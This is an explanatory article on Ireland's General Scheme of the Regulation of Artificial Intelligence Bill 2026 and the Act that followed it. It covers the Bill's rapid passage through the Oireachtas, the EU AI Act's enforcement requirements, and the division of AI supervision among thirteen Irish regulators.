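# Ireland's General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 and the enforcement system it created

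## What did Ireland publish, and why does an EU law need an Irish one?

The *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* is the outline of an Irish law for enforcing the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment published the 180-page document on 4 February 2026. The department proposed a new public body, the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann), to coordinate enforcement, and set out how existing regulators would investigate companies and how an investigation could end in a fine. A revised version became law when the President signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (the Irish Act) on 21 July 2026, and most of the Act has been in force since 31 July.

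### The document

The General Scheme (the Scheme) has eight Parts. Its provisions, which Irish drafters call Heads, are numbered 1 to 111, plus Heads 10A and 40A. Most open with "To provide that", give a draft of the legal text, and close with an explanatory note on its purpose. Head 7, for instance, is a single sentence that lets the minister choose the day the AI Office is established. Its note, on deadlines and interim arrangements, fills most of a page.

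Part 5 of the General Scheme, on fines and the procedure for imposing them, takes up 75 of the 180 pages. Part 2, on the AI Office, takes up another 42, and funding gets one. Almost nothing in the document concerns how companies should build or use AI, because the EU AI Act already covers that.

The department borrowed much of the text from existing Irish laws. The provisions on court challenges follow a 2023 act on communications regulation, and the AI Office's legal form follows the 2022 act that set up Tailte Éireann, the state's land registration and mapping body. The document is plainly a working draft. Its later pages still carry the header "Draft General Scheme of Regulation of AI Bill 2025", a reference to one set of regulations has "XXX" where the number should be, and the chapter on consequential changes to other laws contains only a commitment to work them out during drafting.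 The note to Head 7 also gives the wrong date for the EU AI Act's entry into force, 2 August 2024 instead of 1 August.

The last page is an annex on the Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment that postponed and changed parts of the EU AI Act. In February 2026 the amendment was still a proposal, so Ireland was preparing to enforce a law whose final wording wasn't settled. The department wrote in the annex that the AI Office and the regulators' powers still had to be in law by 2 August 2026, and that it would bring further proposals to the government if the final EU text required them. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days after the President signed the Irish Act.

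### What a General Scheme is

A general scheme precedes a Bill and guides the people who draft it. The Houses of the Oireachtas (2021), the two chambers of the Irish parliament, describe the process. A department develops a policy and sets it out in numbered heads, with drafting instructions and explanatory notes. It consults the Office of the Attorney General, the government's legal adviser, and then asks the government for approval to draft. If the government agrees, drafters in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel turn the heads into a Bill. A parliamentary committee normally examines the general scheme before the Bill's text is final, and can invite outside witnesses.

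A general scheme therefore has no legal force, so it places no duties on companies and gives regulators no powers. According to the Houses of the Oireachtas guide to lawmaking, a Bill becomes law only when both the Dáil (the lower house) and the Seanad (the upper house) have passed it and the President has signed it, and some acts then take effect only when a minister brings them into force.

The Scheme's numbering doesn't carry over to the Bill either. The Bill that the government published on 19 June has 139 sections in ten Parts, plus four Schedules, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament by the parliament's research service. The Scheme remains useful because its notes give the department's reasons at length, but where its wording differs from the Irish Act, the Act applies.

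### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has 113 articles and 13 annexes. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It applies to public bodies as well as companies, and it covers a business outside the EU if the business places an AI system on the EU market or if people use the system's output in the EU. Lynch and Davis list the main exclusions: AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, AI developed solely for scientific research, and free and open-source systems that are neither high-risk nor prohibited.

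How much the law requires depends on how much harm a system could do.

- Article 5 bans some uses outright. One of these prohibited practices is social scoring, in which someone rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result.
- High-risk AI systems are legal, but only under strict conditions. Software that screens job applicants is an example.
- Some systems carry a duty of openness. People talking to a chatbot should know that they are dealing with a machine, unless the context makes it obvious.
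- Most other AI, such as a spam filter, poses little or no risk, and the EU AI Act places few demands on it.

The final text of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), has already extended the list of prohibited practices to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply even if the provider never meant its system to produce such material, provided that the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it.

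A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent check under the EU product laws in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety part, so a feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people or property. High-risk systems must meet conditions that include risk assessment, controls on the data, technical documentation and human oversight.

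Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a tool for screening job applicants and a hospital uses it to recruit nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The firm does most of the preparatory work, including the documentation, but the hospital has duties in how it uses the tool. Importers and distributors also have duties.

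General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are regulated separately from these risk categories. They can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Their providers have duties on transparency and copyright, and providers of the models that could cause the widest harm also have duties on cybersecurity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them through its EU AI Office, which is separate from the AI Office of Ireland. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model", in which the Commission and the member states share the work. The Irish law provides for Ireland's share of that work.

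### Why companies had duties before Ireland legislated

EU legislation takes two main forms, directives and regulations. A directive sets a goal, and each country then writes its own law to reach it. For example, Ireland's parliament passed the Criminal Law (Human Trafficking) (Amendment) Act 2013 to put an EU directive on trafficking into Irish law. A regulation doesn't need to be written into national law, because the same text is law in every member state from the day it applies. Lawyers call this direct applicability. The EU AI Act is a regulation, and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment writes on its page about the Scheme that the Act has "direct legal effect".

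So the duties of providers and deployers never depended on a vote in the Irish parliament. Before the first debate, Lynch and Davis told members that those obligations were "already in Irish law". For example, an employer in Cork who used AI to read staff emotions in March 2025, with no medical or safety reason, would have been breaking an EU-wide ban that had applied since the previous month. But Ireland did not name anyone to enforce the ban until July 2025, when it did so through a ministerial regulation. The inspectors' powers and the procedure for fines came only with the Irish Act a year later.

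EU legislators left that gap on purpose. They set the duties in the AI Act but let each country design much of the enforcement to fit its own institutions, because countries differ in which bodies already supervise medical devices or banks, and in whether a regulator can impose fines or only a court can.

### What each member state has to supply

The largest item is a set of authorities, which the EU AI Act calls national competent authorities. Article 70 requires each country to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems in its field comply with the law and acts when they do not. A notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, the specialist organisations that carry out the independent assessments some high-risk systems need before they go on sale. It does not assess the AI itself.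 Under Head 108 of the Scheme, it could inspect a notified body and withdraw its approval if the body's standards fell.

One market surveillance authority in each country must also serve as the single point of contact, through which the Commission and other member states deal with that country on the EU AI Act. Head 9 of the Scheme made the AI Office of Ireland a market surveillance authority so that it could be the contact point, though the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment acknowledged in the note that the Office had no sector to supervise.

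Besides naming authorities, governments must give them adequate money, equipment and staff, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page. The staff must include enough permanent people with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, each government must report to the Commission on whether these resources are adequate.

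Under Article 99, each country must also set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". These can include warnings and other measures besides fines. The country decides whether courts or other bodies impose the fines, and whether and how far its own public authorities can be fined. Companies must get due process and be able to challenge the outcome in court.

Article 57 also requires at least one AI regulatory sandbox. A sandbox is a supervised programme that lets a developer train and test a new system for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with a regulator.

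Finally, Article 77 requires a public list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. These bodies do not enforce the EU AI Act, but they can use it in their own work. Under the version on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, which predates the Digital Omnibus, they can demand the documentation for Annex III systems when their work requires it. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. Since the Digital Omnibus, they send their requests for documents to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers they have under other laws to go straight to a company.

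Countries have found it much easier to name fundamental rights bodies than competent authorities. As of 17 June 2026, all 27 member states had named their rights bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026), a website that tracks the law. It rated the position on competent authorities as clear in only 9 countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6. Austria, one of the six, had opened an AI advice desk but had not appointed its market surveillance or notifying authorities. The difference is not very surprising, because the rights bodies are mostly existing institutions, whereas a competent authority needs new powers, staff and money.

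In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus (the reasons that precede the legal text), EU legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities and in producing technical standards as reasons for postponing the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Ireland had named its authorities by then, but they lacked a full set of powers.

### The 7% figure

EU law, not Ireland, sets the largest possible fine, which is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This ceiling appears in paragraph 3 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, which reproduces the EU text, and it is the same in every member state. It applies only to prohibited practices. Other breaches have lower ceilings, and small companies are treated more leniently.

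Ireland had to decide who could impose such a fine and by what steps, because a maximum fine deters no one if nobody has the power to impose it. Under the Scheme, independent adjudicators would decide whether a breach had occurred and set the amount of the fine. Head 89 provided that their decision would take effect only once the High Court had confirmed it. The Bill kept independent adjudication under the oversight of the courts.

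When the department announced the Bill on 17 June 2026, it described it as a technical measure that "does not add to the obligations placed on regulated entities" by the EU AI Act. This is true of the rules on AI itself. A provider in Ireland must prepare the same documentation as one in Spain, and the same practices are banned in both countries.

It is less obviously right about the cost of being regulated. Head 111 of the Scheme allowed regulators that already charge their industries a levy to extend it to the companies they supervise under the EU AI Act, and Head 57 set penalties for ignoring a notice from an Irish authority. EU law required Ireland to have some form of working enforcement, but it did not prescribe a levy. A company charged one under the Scheme would have owed the money because of a choice made in Ireland.

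## How did the blueprint become law in under six months?

The President signed the Irish Act 167 days after the department published the Scheme. Parliament had the Bill for only the last 32 of those days, and the Dáil finished with it in 11. The preparation took much longer, beginning in May 2024, before the EU AI Act entered into force.

### From consultation to Scheme

In May 2024 the enterprise department asked the public how Ireland should implement the EU AI Act. According to Lynch and Davis, the department mainly wanted views on how to arrange the competent authorities. It later published the submissions and a summary.

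On 4 March 2025, the government decided to regulate AI through bodies that already supervised particular sectors, rather than set up one regulator for all AI. It called this a distributed model. It named eight of the bodies, including the Central Bank and the Commission for Railway Regulation, and left the choice of a lead regulator for later. Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme of AI Bill* dates a second government decision on the model to 22 July 2025.

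The first designations appeared in *Iris Oifigiúil*, the state gazette, on 29 July 2025, a week after the second decision and four days before the EU's deadline for naming authorities. Ireland was almost a year late in meeting another 2 August 2025 deadline, for setting penalties and notifying the Commission of them.

### The hearings and the Data Bill

Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, referred the Scheme to the parliamentary committee that covers his department on 28 January 2026, a week before its publication on 4 February. The committee held its first hearing that day and three more on 15 April, 6 May and 13 May. It also invited written submissions from individuals and organisations, as Irish Legal News' *Oireachtas committee seeks views on AI and data bills* reported.

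The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), the state's human rights body, gave evidence at the last hearing. The title of its press release, *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (IHREC, 2026), lists its main criticisms. The government approved the Bill for publication five weeks later.

The committee was examining two outlines at once. Burke had also sent it the General Scheme of the Data Bill 2025, on data governance, with a letter saying he intended to combine the two during drafting. The government's list of planned laws for the summer still listed them as one bill, the "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill and Non-Personal Data Bill 2026", marked for priority publication. But the Bill published in June contained none of the data provisions. Leaving them out probably made the August deadline easier to meet,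 since ministers had one less subject to get through parliament. It also meant that the committee had split its four hearings between the AI outline and another that went no further that summer.

A committee normally ends this kind of scrutiny with a report. On 23 June, the day before the Dáil debate began, Lynch and Davis wrote that the committee had published neither its report nor the outcome of its two consultations. Members could read the record of the hearings, but they did not have any published recommendations to compare the Bill with, nor did the officials who drafted it. Lynch and Davis were also short of time, and told members that they could not compare Ireland's arrangements with those of other member states in as much detail as they had intended.

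### Five weeks in parliament

The formal stages went as follows.

- **17 June:** The government approved the Bill for publication.
- **19 June:** The government introduced it in the Dáil as Bill No. 69 of 2026.
- **24 June:** The Dáil completed Second Stage, the debate on a Bill's general principles.
- **30 June:** The Dáil completed Committee Stage, when members go through the text and propose amendments, and all its remaining stages.
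- **1 July:** The Seanad completed its own Second Stage. The dates for both houses come from the Chartered Governance Institute's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), which professionals in company governance read for legal updates.
- **21 July:** President Catherine Connolly signed the Bill, as the President of Ireland's *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) records.
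- **31 July:** The Act came into operation, apart from two paragraphs of one definition, under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026).

The Seanad had probably finished by about 16 July, because the Irish Constitution normally requires the President to sign a Bill five to seven days after receiving it.

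Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, opened the Dáil debate. The Anglo Celt, a local newspaper, reported in *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026) that she called AI "one of the defining technologies of our era" and warned that without oversight it could amplify discrimination or exploit vulnerable people.

Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, didn't oppose the Bill, and its speaker Rose Conway-Walsh welcomed it in a speech transcribed by VideoParlament, a website of parliamentary recordings, under the title *Rose Conway-Walsh*. Her reservations were mostly about what the government would do with the new system. She wanted the AI Office to have enough money, staff and independence, and a board whose members between them knew about computer science, equality law, workers' rights and consumer protection. She also asked for a national plan for people who lose their jobs to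 AI, citing an estimate by the Department of Finance and the Economic and Social Research Institute, a Dublin think tank, that AI could displace around 7% of Irish jobs in the short to medium term. But she warned against loading small businesses with paperwork. Little of this required the Dáil to reject the Bill, though members could have written the board's composition into it.

### Two hours for 139 sections

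The Oireachtas' *Order of Business* (2026) sets out the government's proposed timetable for 30 June, which gave members two hours to complete Committee Stage and everything after it. If they hadn't finished by then, the chair would put a single question to the vote, covering only amendments that the minister had tabled or accepted. Any opposition amendment that members hadn't reached would fall. Two hours allowed about 52 seconds for each section of the Bill, with no time left for the Schedules.

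Irish politicians call this kind of deadline a guillotine. PubAffairs (2026), a network for lobbying and government relations professionals, counts the AI Bill among 14 whose final Dáil debate the government had cut short by that point in 2026. Some of the others were more contentious. Members fully debated only 15 of more than 300 amendments to a Bill overhauling the asylum system, and debated 9 of 69 amendments to one on private renting. On 30 June the government proposed the same two-hour limit for two other Bills, one on a strategic gas reserve and one on passenger numbers at Dublin Airport.

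Sinéad Gibney of the Social Democrats objected to the timetable in the final debate. She said members had had "four Dáil sitting days and seven working days" with the text, and that 11 calendar days between publication and enactment were not parliamentary scrutiny. Her count is right for the Dáil, from 19 June to 30 June, but the Bill still had to pass the Seanad and didn't become law for another three weeks. Her complaint about the Dáil's 11 days is still fair, because it is the house that voters elect directly.

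Paul Murphy, of the small left-wing party People Before Profit, thought the time limit was distorting the debate. In a speech transcribed as VideoParlament's *Paul Murphy*, he complained that detailed work that belonged in committee had been squeezed into two hours. He said members were therefore using the time meant for amendments to make general speeches about AI, because they would get no other chance. He did so himself, admitting at the start that he hadn't meant to speak on those amendments and then arguing that AI was currently doing more harm than good.

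The amendments then before the Dáil concerned the AI Office's independence from the enterprise department. Murphy supported their aim but assumed the minister would reject them all. He said he hoped the debate would reach section 9, on the Office's functions.

He was right about the outcome. The law firm Matheson reports in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) that no amendment passed in either house, so the Act has the same text as the Bill of 19 June. Matheson calls this somewhat unusual for an Irish law. The absence of government amendments is perhaps odder, because ministers often use the later stages to correct their own drafting, and officials had prepared this long Bill against a deadline. Leaving the Bill unamended did save time in July, since the Dáil has to consider any changes the Seanad makes to a Bill that began in the Dáil.

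### The government's reasons for haste

On the day the government approved the Bill, Burke said he looked forward to its "swift passage through the Houses". In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), he and Smyth justified the law mainly by citing Ireland's obligations under the EU AI Act and its coming presidency of the Council of the EU.

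The first reason was the deadline of 2 August 2026, when most of the EU AI Act's remaining provisions were due to apply. The opposition accepted that the date mattered, and Conway-Walsh called it an "important deadline". By the end of June it was clear that the Digital Omnibus would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which removed some of the pressure. But most of the transparency duties still applied from 2 August, and Ireland still had no procedure for fining anyone who broke the bans in Article 5. If the Bill had slipped past the summer recess, that gap would have lasted into the autumn at least.

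The 2 August deadline is a good argument for passing the law in July, but a much weaker one for limiting the Dáil debate to two hours. The EU had set the date in 2024, and the government then took 21 months to get from its consultation to the Scheme. Even after that late start, the Act was signed twelve days before the deadline, so there was probably time for another evening of debate.

The Council presidency gave Ireland a reputational reason to pass the Bill, but its legal obligations would have been the same without it. The Council is where ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws, and governments take turns to chair it for six months. Ireland's turn ran from 1 July to the end of December 2026, starting the day after the Dáil passed the Bill. It would have been awkward to chair the Council without the means to enforce one of the EU's best-known laws. Burke said the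 Bill would send "a clear signal" of Ireland's commitment to responsible AI, and Smyth said that meeting the EU obligations would strengthen the country's position as a centre for digital regulation.

The Anglo Celt reported that Smyth repeated in the Dáil the department's position that the Bill left the EU duties unchanged. The Bill gave members nothing to amend on those duties, but it also contained decisions that were Ireland's to make. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) has sections on who sits on the AI Office's board and on the minister's power to give the Office directions. Murphy and Conway-Walsh were contesting these matters.

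The Bill also amended four other acts, including the laws on the Central Bank and on freedom of information. One amendment went beyond AI, giving the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the consumer regulator, a new general procedure for imposing penalties. The drafters then added breaches of the EU AI Act to that procedure. The Scheme had left such changes to the drafting stage, so the committee probably held its hearings without much of this wording, and the Dáil had 11 days to consider it.

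PubAffairs gives arguments for and against the guillotine. In its favour, a government that passes laws early has time to make them work before the next election. As an example of the danger, PubAffairs cites Northern Ireland, where politicians rushed through free hospital parking in 2022 and have since postponed it twice because there was no money to replace the lost income. No comparable failure in the Irish Act has come to light. But Conway-Walsh had a similar worry about money and staff, and with two hours on the text of the Bill, members had little opportunity to press ministers on it.

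The speed meant that the government would have to amend the law afterwards. EU negotiators had agreed on the Digital Omnibus on 7 May, six weeks before the Irish Bill appeared, but the Council approved it only on 29 June, the day before the Dáil's final votes. The government chose to pass the Bill rather than wait for the final EU text and risk missing August. Matheson reported that, according to the minister, a second Act would follow in autumn 2026 to deal with the Digital Omnibus. Members would then have another chance to propose the changes they had no time to debate in June.

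## Which regulator handles which AI system, and why are there so many?

Thirteen Irish bodies supervise AI systems under the EU AI Act, each in its own field. For example, the Workplace Relations Commission handles hiring software, and the Central Bank handles banks' credit scoring. Press reports usually give the number as 15 because they also count two government ministers, who approve the organisations that assess products before sale. Eight of the thirteen follow from default rules in the Act, and the government chose the other five.

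### The division of work

In the notes to Head 38 of the Scheme, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment divided the work by product and by use. Six regulators cover AI in products subject to the laws listed in Annex I of the EU AI Act. They already enforce those laws, so the toy regulator, for example, handles AI in toys. Seven more regulators cover particular uses of AI, mostly those listed in Annex III, and some of the prohibited practices.

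The Irish Act leaves the remits to ministerial regulations instead of repeating this division. The first set, S.I. 366, is the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025). A year later, a second set, S.I. 405, added more market surveillance authorities, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's summary of the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) dates the change to 31 July 2026, the day the Irish Act came into operation.

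The remits in this table are those of the Scheme. All 13 bodies also appear in the Irish Act.

| Regulator | AI systems in its field | Part of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Authority | Machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres; protective equipment and gas appliances for non-domestic use | Annex I |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys; protective equipment and gas appliances for domestic use | Annex I |
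| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices, including laboratory tests | Annex I |
| Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) | Radio equipment; digital infrastructure | Annex I; Annex III, point 2 |
| Marine Survey Office | Recreational boats and personal watercraft | Annex I |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableways | Annex I |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Financial services that it regulates, including prohibited practices | Article 74(6); Annex III, point 5; Article 5 |
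| Data Protection Commission | Law enforcement, border control, justice and elections; some prohibited practices | Article 74(8); parts of Annex III and Article 5 |
| Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator) | Transparency duties and some prohibited practices on online platforms and in broadcasting | Article 50; parts of Article 5 |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | Annex III, point 2 |
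| Health Service Executive | Essential public health services and emergency triage | Annex III, point 5 |
| National Transport Authority | Road traffic | Annex III, point 2 |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Hiring and managing workers; the ban on reading emotions at work | Annex III, point 4; Article 5(1)(f) |

Some of these remits are smaller than the regulator's name suggests. The Commission for Railway Regulation is an AI regulator because it enforces the EU law on cableways, one of the twelve product laws in Section A of Annex I, and not because it regulates trains. Ireland has one cable car, which connects Dursey Island to the Cork mainland.

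Two regulators can also divide responsibility for a single type of product. The consumer regulator handles gas heaters for houses, and the Health and Safety Authority handles those for factories. This division predates the use of AI in heaters. The Digital Omnibus has since changed how the EU AI Act overlaps with product safety laws, so a manufacturer should check the first six rows against the current text of Annex I.

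The Data Protection Commission's entry is the least precise. The department gave it "certain parts" of Annex III and of the prohibited practices, without saying which. In *Key Points from the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, King, Vasile and Green (2026) take this to mean some biometric and law enforcement uses. Their reading fits Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act, which covers biometric systems used by police, border or judicial authorities, and most other AI in those fields.

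### Why thirteen

The EU AI Act pushes every member state towards having several regulators. Under Article 74(3), the bodies that already enforce the Annex I product laws also supervise high-risk AI in those products, unless the country opts out. Article 74(6) does the same for financial supervisors. Under Article 74(8), the data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, supervises high-risk AI used in law enforcement, migration and justice.

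Ireland didn't opt out, so these rules gave it eight regulators: six product regulators, the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission. The government named the same eight in its decision of March 2025, which the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) justified by the "deep knowledge and expertise" of existing regulators.

The default rules left many areas uncovered, including employment, utilities, road traffic, public services and the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. The government gave these to five more existing bodies instead of a single new agency: Coimisiún na Meán, the utilities regulator, the Health Service Executive, the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. The debate about whether Ireland has too many AI regulators is really about these five, because a country with a dedicated AI agency would normally still have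 the other eight or their equivalents.

### Thirteen or fifteen?

Ireland has 13 market surveillance authorities and four notifying authorities. ComReg and the Health Products Regulatory Authority are both, so there are 15 competent authorities in all. The other two notifying authorities are the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment and the Minister for Transport.

On 16 September 2025, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) announced that Burke had confirmed the designation of 15 authorities. *Ready, set, regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes seven of them as designated that day, in addition to the first eight. The seven were the two ministers and the five bodies that the government had chosen itself.

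This account is a little generous to the government. S.I. 366 had already named both ministers in July, but the department wrote in the Scheme in February 2026 that the formal designation of the five other bodies was still under way. Those five therefore spent months on the official list of AI regulators without a legal designation. S.I. 405 almost certainly designated them, more than ten months after the announcement, since the Irish Act treats all five as market surveillance authorities.

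The Irish Act also lists 11 authorities that use its new procedure for fines. The list leaves out the Central Bank and the consumer regulator because each has its own procedure. The total could also rise by one. The Scheme would have made the AI Office of Ireland a market surveillance authority, but the Bill dropped this role, as William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) reported. Matheson wrote after the signing that the government intended to restore the role by ministerial regulation.

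### Who approves the assessors

Notified bodies, which assess some products before sale, are often private companies. Suppose a Dublin testing company wants to become one and assess medical devices that contain AI. It applies to the Health Products Regulatory Authority, which checks whether the company has the necessary skills and is independent of the manufacturers. If so, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object.

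S.I. 366 divides this job by product.

- The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment covers machinery, toys, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, protective equipment and gas appliances.
- The Minister for Transport covers recreational craft and cableways.
- The Health Products Regulatory Authority covers medical devices and laboratory tests.
- ComReg covers radio equipment.

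Heads 107 to 110 of the Scheme covered the functions, powers, independence and confidentiality of these four authorities. The Irish Act has no equivalent part. Notifying authorities don't need one for their basic work, because the EU AI Act, which applies directly, sets out in detail how they assess and monitor notified bodies. The Irish Act did keep the duty of confidentiality in section 64, which makes it an offence for the staff of any competent authority to disclose confidential information without permission.

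The independence rules matter more in Ireland than they might elsewhere because two of the four notifying authorities are ministers. Article 28 of the EU AI Act bars notifying authorities from selling assessments or consultancy. It also requires that different people assess an applicant and decide whether to approve it. A minister can comply by assigning these tasks to separate teams of officials, though the enterprise minister is also responsible for attracting technology companies to Ireland.

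S.I. 366 names notifying authorities only for Annex I products. Most Annex III systems don't need one, because their providers assess themselves. Biometric systems are the exception because their providers may need a notified body if they haven't fully followed the official technical standards. An Irish provider in that position could use a notified body in another member state, so the omission is an inconvenience at most.

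### Five cases

The high-risk rules don't apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, so some of these regulators have little to enforce for now. But companies are already designing the systems that will have to comply.

A firm that sells a **CV-screening tool** and a hospital that uses it to recruit nurses both answer to the Workplace Relations Commission, because recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III. The Commission normally deals with employment disputes and inspects employers. If the tool also read candidates' emotions from video interviews, it would probably break the ban in Article 5, and the same regulator would handle that. The Workplace Relations Commission would also be responsible if a bank used the tool to hire staff, because the Central Bank covers only AI that a financial firm uses in direct connection with its financial services, and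 recruitment isn't one of them.

A bank answers to the Central Bank when it uses AI to decide who gets a loan. But the department wrote in the note to Head 39 that the Central Bank's role was "limited to regulated financial service providers", which usually excludes the software firm that built the credit-scoring tool. The Scheme named no other regulator for that firm, even though, as the provider, it would have most of the duties.

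A doll with a chatbot inside goes first to the consumer regulator, which enforces toy safety law. The doll counts as high-risk only if toy safety law requires an independent check and the AI is either a safety part of the doll or itself the product. A doll that only chats may well not be high-risk. It still has to comply with Article 5, which bans AI that exploits a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and with the duty to make clear that the child is talking to a machine. The Scheme's tables don't assign either rule to the consumer regulator, whose entry covers only toy safety law. If the doll has Wi-Fi, it is also radio equipment, which ComReg regulates.

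A program that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device, so the Health Products Regulatory Authority handles it. *Who is going to regulate AI in Ireland?*, by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, points out that this regulator already supervises medical devices containing AI under existing law, so the manufacturer would be dealing with a regulator it knows. The boundary is less clear in emergency departments. Software that decides which patients a hospital sees first may be a medical device, but it is also emergency triage, which the Scheme gave to the Health Service Executive.

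When an advertiser posts a deepfake of a politician praising its product, Coimisiún na Meán covers the transparency duties on online platforms. The advertiser must disclose that the video is artificial. The company whose tool made the video must mark it so that software can detect it, a duty that took effect on 2 December 2026. A private person who makes such a video for fun isn't a deployer under the EU AI Act and doesn't have to label it. If the same company made both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the European Commission may supervise the tool instead.

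The Scheme doesn't assign a regulator to tools that generate sexual deepfakes of real people. These tools have been among the prohibited practices since 2 December, but EU legislators added that ban months after the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment had written the Scheme. The Scheme split the older prohibited practices between several regulators, with Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission each taking "certain parts". When the department brought the rest of the Irish Act into operation, it held back the new procedure for fines for these two regulators only.

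### When two regulators could claim the same case

The doll and the triage software each have two possible regulators under the EU AI Act alone. Under data protection law, the Data Protection Commission also has an interest in nearly every case in which a system uses information about people. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) lists co-operation and information sharing among the Bill's main purposes.

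Head 47 of the Scheme dealt with co-operation between authorities. The corresponding provision of the Irish Act, section 63, allows market surveillance authorities to sign co-operation agreements with one another. An agreement must let each regulator share any information the other needs to enforce the EU AI Act, and must let each stand aside when it is satisfied that the other is already dealing with the matter.

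For the doll, the consumer regulator and ComReg could agree that the consumer regulator leads on complaints about what a toy says to children, and ComReg on faults in its wireless connection. If a parent complained to ComReg about what the doll said, ComReg could pass the file to the consumer regulator and take no further part. The consumer regulator would then have to keep ComReg's information as confidential as ComReg did.

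The agreements must be in writing. The regulators have to send copies to the ministers concerned within a month and then publish them online, so a company can find out in advance which regulator is likely to contact it. The regulators can also sign agreements with bodies that aren't AI regulators, including the police, the tax authority, the national accreditation board, the AI Office and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

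However, section 63 permits regulators to sign an agreement but does not require it, and sets no deadline. It also doesn't specify who decides when both regulators want a case, or when each thinks the other should take it. Under section 9, the AI Office can coordinate the authorities and support joint investigations, but its listed functions don't include assigning a case to one of them. In a small country where the regulators' chief executives all know one another, informal agreement will probably settle most disputes. It is less likely to work when a case is expensive and neither regulator has the staff for it.

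A company can't escape a fine by showing that the regulator broke a co-operation agreement, because section 63 provides that such a failure doesn't invalidate the use of any power. It could still argue that the regulator had no remit. The inspection powers in the Irish Act mostly concern a "relevant AI product", which section 2 defines as one for which that regulator "stands designated". A company facing a large fine has good reason to dispute in court whether its product fits that definition, so the wording of the designation regulations matters a great deal.

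### The case for using existing regulators

In the first question of its 2024 public consultation, the department set out a range "from a centralised model to a more distributed, sector-based approach" and warned of trade-offs, as the Law Society of Ireland recorded in its submission.

The main argument for the distributed model is that AI rules are hard to apply without knowing the field. To judge whether a diagnostic tool is accurate enough, an inspector has to know how doctors use it and what happens when it misses something. The Health Products Regulatory Authority employs people who know this. A general AI agency would have to hire or borrow them. In an article on the Scheme, Matheson hoped that the authorities would use their existing expertise in this way and noted that AI touches essentially every regulated sector.

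Companies also benefit. A medical device manufacturer already sends its safety documentation to one regulator, and would gain little from explaining the same product to a second that looks only at the software. The EU AI Act's product rules are written on the assumption that a manufacturer can combine the two sets of checks.

Existing regulators also already had powers, while a new agency would have started with no staff, case files or experience of defending lawsuits. The department said the Central Bank had an "extensive suite" of powers, so it chose to add the EU AI Act to the laws the bank already enforces. Forvis Mazars notes that the Data Protection Commission had opened investigations into AI companies, including xAI, over their use of personal data, without waiting for any AI law.

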